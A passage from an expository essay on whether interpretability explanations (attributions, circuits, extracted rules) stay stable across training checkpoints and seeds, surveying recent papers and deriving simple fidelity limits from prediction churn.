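An accurate explanation, however, has to change when the model does. The earlier model scores an object as w₁ × metal + w₂ × conductor. If training moves the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, copper scores 1 at both checkpoints because it has both properties. But an attribution that gives each feature's true contribution changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). Using straight-line distance, the drift is 0.85 and ERI-M is 0.54. An attribution of (0.5, 0.5) at both checkpoints would have an ERI-M of 1 but be wrong both times. It would also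 hide the change for graphite, a non-metallic conductor, whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, a faithful ranking puts "metal" first at one checkpoint and "conductor" first at the other. A stable ranking that puts one of them first is wrong about one checkpoint, and a ranking that leaves them tied is incomplete. The paper also measures this instability in ten copies of the language model DistilBERT, each with its attention weights slightly perturbed at random. The copies' rankings of the tokens in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.637, though random perturbations may differ from the changes that training makes.

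How stable a model's explanations seem also depends on the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers at epochs 8 and 19 of their training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both epochs. Two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, highlighted the regions that mattered to each answer. The table gives the average overlap, which is the area highlighted at both epochs divided by the area highlighted at either:

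| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

With the same weights and images, InceptionV3 looks the most stable under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. Some of the change between epochs may well reflect real changes in the networks. Most of each network was still frozen at epoch 8, and later training updated more layers, so a network could have reached the same correct prediction using different features of the image.

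Less detailed explanations tend to agree more often. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared copies of route-planning networks trained from four seeds. Attributions agreed on the most important location about half the time, but on the most important family of features between 63% and 99% of the time, depending on the network. Part of this difference is expected because there are fewer families than locations, which makes chance agreement more likely.

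### When token importance stops changing

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tried to find when a model's explanations settle. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models for five epochs on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, the tokens in 500 fixed examples were ranked by their attributions. The drift at an epoch is one minus the average rank correlation with the previous epoch.

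The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of that epoch's drift and the next epoch's drift is no higher than the run's median drift. It fell at epoch 3 in every run. In the ordinary runs, accuracy at that point averaged 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak.

The agreement between runs is less informative than it looks because the definition of the stabilization point almost guarantees it. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If these fall steadily, their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average of D₂ and D₃ is above this median and the average of D₃ and D₄ equals it, so the stabilization point is always epoch 3. Even drifts of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 would give this result, although the rankings would still be changing almost as much as at the start. The drift curves do show an early drop, but a fixed threshold would better determine when the rankings have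 settled.

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a misleading clue, a special token that matched the correct label, to the start of 80% of the training examples but left it out of the validation examples. The share of the attribution that went to this token peaked near epoch 3, so the rankings were settling just as the models seemed to rely most on the clue. The attributions may have described the model accurately, but their stability did not show that the model was using good evidence.

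Validation accuracy was of little use as a warning. One model reached 84.6% on the question task with the misleading token and 88.9% without it, but a researcher with only the first run would have had nothing to compare it with.

### One model explained five times

Repeated attempts to explain the same unchanged model can give different rules. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) showed this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, using models that other researchers had trained to follow a known rule in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. Given a description of a car's year, price, fuel economy and other features, each model decides whether to buy the car.

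An agent based on a language model received ten of the network's decisions, along with scores from an interpretability tool for how much each feature mattered. It then wrote the rule the network seemed to follow. A second language model applied this rule to 90 new cases to measure the rule's fidelity.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent five times on each of two models. The first model bought any car from 2010 or earlier. All five attempts recovered this rule, with a fidelity of 100%. The second model's rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and none of the attempts fully recovered it:

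| Attempt | Features in the recovered rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior, price | 76% |
| 2 | Interior, price, fuel economy | 87% |
| 3 | Interior, condition, drivetrain | 47% |
| 4 | Fuel economy | 57% |
| 5 | Interior, price | 77% |

The second and third attempts explained the same model, but the language model that wrote the rules produced different ones. If the attempts had come from two checkpoints of one run, it would have looked as if the model had stopped considering price and a good explanation had become useless. Because the rules can vary like this, Wang and colleagues ran each agent five times for their main comparisons, discarded the highest and lowest fidelity, and averaged the other three, which gives 70% for the second model.

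### The same-checkpoint control

A study of checkpoints therefore needs to repeat the explanation on the same checkpoint before it attributes any difference to training. Suppose the explanation is a set of attributions. Repeated attempts at checkpoint A scatter around an average a with variance V₁, and attempts at checkpoint B scatter around an average b with variance V₂. If the attempts are independent, the expected squared distances are

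between one attempt at A and one at B: |a − b|² + V₁ + V₂

between two attempts at A: 2V₁

between two attempts at B: 2V₂

Subtracting the average of the last two lines from the first leaves |a − b|², the part due to the change in the model. Without repeated attempts, a researcher can't separate this part from the scatter.

The same reasoning gives the number of attempts needed to compare fidelity between checkpoints. The five fidelities for the second car-buying model have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With five attempts at each of two checkpoints, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 10 points, so a difference of less than 20 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same confidence would take more than 20 attempts per checkpoint.

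Some methods always give the same result on the same inputs, so the repeated attempts should use different examples of the same kind, as Wilam did with two sets of prompts when measuring changes in neurons. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits in three fixed language models. They repeatedly drew new sets of examples at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.561, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. If circuits from two checkpoints overlapped by the same amount, this would not be evidence that training had changed anything.

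These random draws leave out about a third of the original examples, which may exaggerate the instability. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated examples, just below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They found that changing the search settings could produce an almost entirely different circuit, so the settings have to be the same at every checkpoint.

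*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reduces the scatter by searching for the circuit on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components that the search includes consistently. These components come with a statistical guarantee against a limited number of changes to the examples, but not against changes to the weights, so a comparison of checkpoints would still have to test the effect of those.

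Some variation within a checkpoint comes from the wording of the prompts rather than from noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that differently worded prompts for the same task tend to activate different circuits. Researchers who used one wording at the first checkpoint and another at the second could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of training. They should use the same wordings at both and report the results for each wording separately. They also need to repeat the attempts at each checkpoint and for each rule, because five perfect recoveries of the simple car-buying rule did not predict how much the attempts at the more complex one would vary.

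## What a fixed rule can explain when answers vary

Researchers faced this problem before large language models existed. Since the late 1980s, they have tried to extract readable if–then rules from trained networks. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed judging such rules by their accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way.

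Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that accuracy and fidelity serve different goals. When a network gets an example wrong, a rule can copy the mistake or correct it, but not both. Someone who wants a readable classifier should therefore ignore fidelity, and someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. Zhou kept consistency as a criterion for both goals. But consistency can also conflict with fidelity, because if two training sessions produce different networks, the rules faithful to them must also differ.

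Suppose networks A and B have churn c, and the rules extracted from them have fidelities f₁ and f₂. Wherever the networks disagree, either the rules also disagree or at least one rule fails to match its network. Therefore

agreement between the rules ≤ 1 − c + (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂)

With 10% churn and two rules of 99% fidelity, the rules can agree on at most 92% of inputs.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, measured both fidelity and consistency. They trained ten small networks from different starting weights, extracted a decision tree from each, and counted the test examples on which all ten trees agreed. In one setting, on data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, the trees had a fidelity of 1.00 but a consistency of only 0.52. Since these trees matched their networks almost perfectly,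 the networks themselves must have differed, even though Schaaf and colleagues partly attribute low consistency to the instability of decision trees.

Requiring all ten trees to agree is also very strict. About 52% of the mushrooms in this dataset are edible, so a single network that classified every mushroom as edible could have produced the low figure, even if the other nine were always right. In that case, two trees picked at random would still agree on about 90% of examples. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) also defines consistency across training sessions, but the same comparison works for checkpoints of one run.

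### The limit for two checkpoints

A fixed deterministic rule gives each input one answer, whichever checkpoint it is meant to explain. If two checkpoints have churn c, the rule can match both of them on the share 1 − c of inputs where they agree. On the rest it can match at most one of the two. Its fidelity, averaged over the two checkpoints, is therefore limited:

average fidelity ≤ (1 − c) × 1 + c × ½ = 1 − c/2

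If two checkpoints give different predictions on 10% of inputs (a churn of 10%), a fixed rule's average agreement with them can be at most 95%. A rule could reach that maximum by matching each checkpoint on 95% of inputs, or by matching one on all inputs and the other on 90%.

The limit applies to rules of any length, even a table that lists an answer for every input. Low fidelity can therefore come from changes between the checkpoints as well as from the rule itself. If a rule's fidelity averages 85% when churn is 10%, 5 points of the shortfall are unavoidable because of those changes, and the other 10 are due to the rule.

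The same limit holds for two runs with different seeds. PolyPythias runs with different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5 on science questions. If the models use four options equally often, this corresponds to a churn of 37.5%, so a fixed rule can match the answers of two such runs at most about 81% of the time on average.

### More than two checkpoints

With several checkpoints, the best possible rule gives each input its most common answer. In this invented example, five checkpoints answer four questions with the options A to D:

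| Question | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Best fixed answer | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | A | A | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | B | C | B | B | C | B | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | D | C | A | C | D | C or D | 2 of 5 |

The best fixed rule matches 14 of the 20 answers, so no fixed rule can have an overall fidelity above 70%. If the best rule gives C for question 4, its fidelity is 100% at the fourth checkpoint but 50% at the third and fifth.

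Nishida and colleagues steadied a model's answers by taking a majority vote across checkpoints. No other fixed set of answers can match those checkpoints more often. The vote's rate of agreement with them is therefore the upper limit for any fixed rule, although the voted answers don't themselves explain the model.

The order of the answers doesn't affect the limit. If the answers to question 3 had been B, B, B, C, C, the best rule would still have matched three of the five, but the answer would have changed at only one of the four transitions instead of three. Low churn between neighbouring checkpoints therefore doesn't guarantee that one rule can fit a long stretch of training.

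Using only a few checkpoints tends to overestimate how accurate a fixed rule can be. Suppose the margin on a two-option question averages one standard deviation from zero, so that a checkpoint gives the less common answer 16% of the time. Over very many independent checkpoints, the best fixed answer matches the checkpoint's answer 84% of the time. Over only two, the average limit is 87%, because the best answer is chosen after seeing both.

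### Explanations that avoid the limit

A separate rule for each checkpoint can reach 100% fidelity every time. *ReasonX* (2026) illustrates this with a model retrained on new data. It splits census records in half, trains a small decision tree on each half to predict income, and compares the two trees' explanations for the same person. Some conditions that would change the first tree's prediction did not fully apply to the second. Intersecting the two sets of conditions shows which changes to the person's record would alter both predictions.

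Using separate rules for different checkpoints is most useful when a few rules cover long stretches of training. If each of a hundred checkpoints needed its own rule, the rules would record the changes without explaining them.

A rule can also have stated exceptions, for which it makes no prediction. In the table, leaving out questions 3 and 4 raises the limit from 70% to 90%, but leaves half of the questions unexplained. The exceptions also have to be recognisable in advance, so that the rule can be tested on new questions. "Pick the metal object, except in questions about insulators" can be tested this way, but "Pick the metal object, except where the answer changes" can't, because nobody can tell which questions it covers before seeing the answers.

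A probabilistic rule assigns a probability to each answer, such as 80% for A and 20% for B on question 2. Drawing answers at random with these probabilities would match the checkpoints only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is worse than always choosing A. The probabilistic rule does better only when we score the probabilities directly, for instance by the average surprisal of the checkpoints' answers. Using natural logarithms, the 80/20 rule scores 0.50 and a 50/50 rule scores 0.69, where lower is better. A rule that is certain of A has an infinite score, because B occurred once.

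### Four readings of the changes

The limit depends on how often answers change, but the choice of explanation also depends on why they change. There are at least four ways to read the variability, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Reading | Which answers change | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule plus noise | Those with small margins, in a scattered way | One rule, with a warning about small margins |
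| Competing rules | Those on which the rules differ, together | Both rules, and when each one applies |
| Many local heuristics | Particular items, and others that share their wording or structure | A long list of narrow rules |
| Graded generalization | Unusual items more than typical ones, with no sharp boundary | A score based on similarity and frequency |

One network could fit different readings for different inputs.

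### One rule plus noise

On this reading, the network has learned one rule, and small changes in the weights sometimes push an answer across the decision threshold. Nishida and colleagues similarly treat fluctuations as something to average out, although they make no claim about rules. If this reading is right, averaging and voting should make individual answers more stable, which is what Nishida's group found.

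However, averaging makes answers steadier regardless of why they vary. If a network alternated between two rules and followed one of them at 60% of checkpoints, a majority vote over enough checkpoints would also give that rule's answers. Calling the variation "noise" could also become a way to excuse any mismatch between a rule and a network.

If noise causes the mismatches, the rule should match the vote much better than it matches single checkpoints. If its fidelity rises from 88% for single checkpoints to 97% for the vote, most of the mismatches disappear, as the noise explanation predicts. If fidelity rises only to 89%, the network's usual answers differ from the rule, and noise is not the main problem. A network that alternates between rules could also pass this test, but its predictions would change together.

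### Competing rules

The best evidence for competing rules comes from grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues. Only the training runs that settled on one rule became stable on unfamiliar sentences. Qin and colleagues argue that the other runs oscillated because the two rules were still competing.

But they knew both rules in advance, because the task was designed around them. In an ordinary language model, a researcher might look for two rules after seeing which answers changed, and could easily find a pair that fits by chance. With 20 yes-or-no features to describe the inputs, there are 40 conditions that use one feature and 760 that join two with "and". If each condition had a 1% chance of fitting the changes by accident, about eight of the 800 would fit.

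The remedy is to choose the rules first and then test them on new inputs and at other checkpoints. Li and colleagues did something similar when they used a network's attention on familiar bracket strings to predict which of two known rules it would follow on unfamiliar ones. In the question task, researchers found both rules inside one network by pruning it, which is further evidence that doesn't depend on the pattern of changes.

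### Many local heuristics

A network might instead rely on many narrow habits, such as choosing "copper" when "electricity" appears nearby. An update that altered one habit would change a few answers and leave the rest unchanged.

The closest controlled evidence suggests that narrow habits alone do not make a network's answers fluctuate. Qin and colleagues trained networks on very few sentence structures, and these networks had narrow habits but gave stable answers.

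A defender could answer that ordinary text, unlike these small datasets, teaches a network many habits that overlap and conflict. That would fit the finding that the same tokens tend to be unstable in language models trained from different seeds, but small margins on those tokens would explain the finding equally well.

This reading is also hard to refute, because a long enough list of heuristics can fit any set of answers. To count as an explanation, each heuristic has to predict answers to new items. If the word "copper" matters, for example, replacing it with "brass" should often change the answer, while rewording the rest of the question usually should not.

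### Graded generalization

In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) reject the assumption that fluent language requires rules. They argue that speakers rely on a large network of "constructions", learned pairings of a form with a function. Many constructions have slots that accept some words more readily than others. For example, a rule with free variables for "X is the new Y" would permit both "50 is the new 40" and "Orange is the new oil", but the second makes little sense. A rule that combines "blue" with a noun would also get Cambridge blue wrong, since it is green.

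On this view, a language model that breaks a rule may still have learned the language well. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a study that found models poorly matched fixed labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Other researchers found a strong positive correlation between the models' graded scores and human judgements of the same sentences.

If a network generalizes by similarity and frequency, it should have smaller margins on unusual items and change its answers to them more often. For example, it might choose "copper" in nearly every question about conductors, but "graphite" only at some checkpoints. This prediction follows from the view of Weissweiler and colleagues, who do not discuss checkpoints themselves.

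One objection is that some networks do follow rules. In the grammar experiments, stable runs scored 0% or 100% on thousands of new sentences. Code, mathematics and formal logic also depend on rules that apply whatever the variables stand for. Weissweiler and colleagues accept this for formal domains, and they allow rule-like constructions in natural language as a limiting case. This reply is reasonable, but it means they can't exclude a rule for any particular behaviour without testing it.

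Answers should change at small margins whether the network follows one rule with noise or generalizes by similarity, so a better test is to take a vote over many checkpoints. If the network follows one rule with noise, the vote should bring most answers back to the rule, whereas unusual items should remain exceptions if it generalizes by similarity.

### One checkpoint, a late stretch or a whole recipe

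A rule may be meant to explain one checkpoint, a late stretch of training, or every network that a training recipe can produce. For one checkpoint with repeatable outputs, the highest possible fidelity is 100%. For a stretch of training, it depends on how much predictions differ between checkpoints, and for a recipe, on how much they differ between runs.

It may be possible to explain a late stretch of training even before the loss has settled. Sengupta and colleagues trained a forecasting network from ten seeds and found that feature attributions stayed similar from one checkpoint to the next, typically scoring at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity, while the validation loss still fluctuated. They suggest using this stability to choose between checkpoints with almost equal loss.

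However, that score compares attributions averaged over inputs, so changes in the explanations of individual inputs can cancel out, just as newly correct and newly wrong answers cancel out in an accuracy figure. Dhayalkar avoids this by comparing rankings within each example.

### The case for studying training history

Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers should consider how a network developed when they explain its finished form. The title likens methods that examine only a model's final state to accounts of an animal's traits that ignore evolution. A structure in a network may be left over from early training, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that does nothing useful.

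Saphra gives the example of text classifiers whose fine-tuned copies fell into clusters that generalized differently. The clusters might have been distinct outcomes of training, or one might have been an earlier stage that every copy would eventually leave. It was impossible to tell which from the final models alone. Earlier checkpoints showed that copies near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster. Saphra therefore recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

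*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, extends the argument, arguing that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why it gave a particular output. One of its examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons once looked like a promising way to understand image classifiers, but later research found that they harmed performance and traced them to an early phase of training.

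Biderman and colleagues also note that averaging over random seeds treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. They want researchers to decide deliberately whether to average, because the right choice depends on the question. For example, someone asking which training texts caused a behaviour may want to know what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, or how much each text contributed to the behaviour in one actual run. The answers can differ because texts that come late in a run tend to have more influence.

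They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict the outcome of training, then intervene in it, and eventually design it. For rule-based explanations, the first step would be to predict from the data which rule a network will learn. If different random seeds lead to two different rules, the best available prediction may be the share of runs that end in each one.

### Looking for what stays the same

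If a network's components change while a behaviour persists, one response is to describe the network at a level where the description stays true. Biderman and colleagues consider it too specific to claim, for example, that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects", because another run or checkpoint may use a different neuron.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the search for such a level part of a general procedure. A researcher starts with a neuron, circuit or other object, tests what it does, and then checks which parts of the account still hold when the seed, task or model size changes. If the neurons change but the algorithm does not, the algorithm is the better object to explain. They give a similar example from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. Retraining an autoencoder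 can change the individual features, even though together they span much the same space.

But a description can also hold at every checkpoint because it is vague. In the table of five checkpoints, "The answer to question 3 is B or C" is right every time, but it rules out only two of the four options. A useful invariant description must therefore also rule out answers or predict the effect of an intervention.

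There may also be no suitable level. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that even high-level mechanisms vary between networks in some settings. For example, networks trained on the same brackets learned different rules.

### Building a fixed interface into the model

Another proposal, made by Srinivas in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, is to constrain the network during training instead of searching for stability afterwards, because training controls a network's outputs but leaves much of its interior arbitrary. For example, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3, so explanations based on slopes would differ greatly. A constraint that makes the network smoother, for instance, would allow fewer such differences.

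Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label training text. The model then passes its predictions through a layer in which the score of each possible token is a sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

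Every run of the recipe computes explanations with the same concept library and the same methods for adding up contributions and marking a missing input, though the weights may differ between runs.

Madsen and colleagues set conditions for trusting these explanations. The concepts must take part in the computation, and their contributions must predict what happens when someone changes a concept. Training must have prepared the model for such changes. The concepts' labels must be accurate, and the concepts together must account for a stated share of the prediction.

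They don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and they warn that labels can be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still be correct, but the label would mislead readers about what the contribution represents.

A fixed interface lets researchers compare explanations from different checkpoints, though the explanations can still differ. If the contributions of "metal" and "conductor" to the score for copper swapped between checkpoints, a researcher could see this directly, without wondering whether "metal" means the same thing in both explanations. But the answers for graphite could still change, and a fixed rule would have the same limit as before.

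### A deployed model is one checkpoint

People usually encounter a model as a single set of weights, and an explanation of those weights can be correct even if other checkpoints would have answered differently. If a bank uses one network to assess loans, a rejected applicant needs to know why that network refused the loan, not what a network trained from a different seed would have decided.

The critics of static explanations accept part of this. Saphra grants that a finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property. Biderman and colleagues agree that explaining a particular output is useful to companies, for example to check a product or comply with rules. But they object that such explanations contribute little to a general theory.

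Changes in predictions between checkpoints are therefore no reason to reject a rule for a deployed model. The rule still has to work on unfamiliar inputs, where the counting rule failed for some of the bracket networks, and it has to be tested again after every model update.

Other checkpoints can still help identify which of the deployed model's answers are fragile. An answer that changes between neighbouring checkpoints often has a small margin, so rewording the question slightly may also change it in the deployed model.

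A claim about what a kind of training produces needs more evidence than a claim about one network. One checkpoint can show that a particular network follows the hierarchical rule, but not that the training data leads networks to that rule, because a network trained on the same data with another seed may learn the linear rule.
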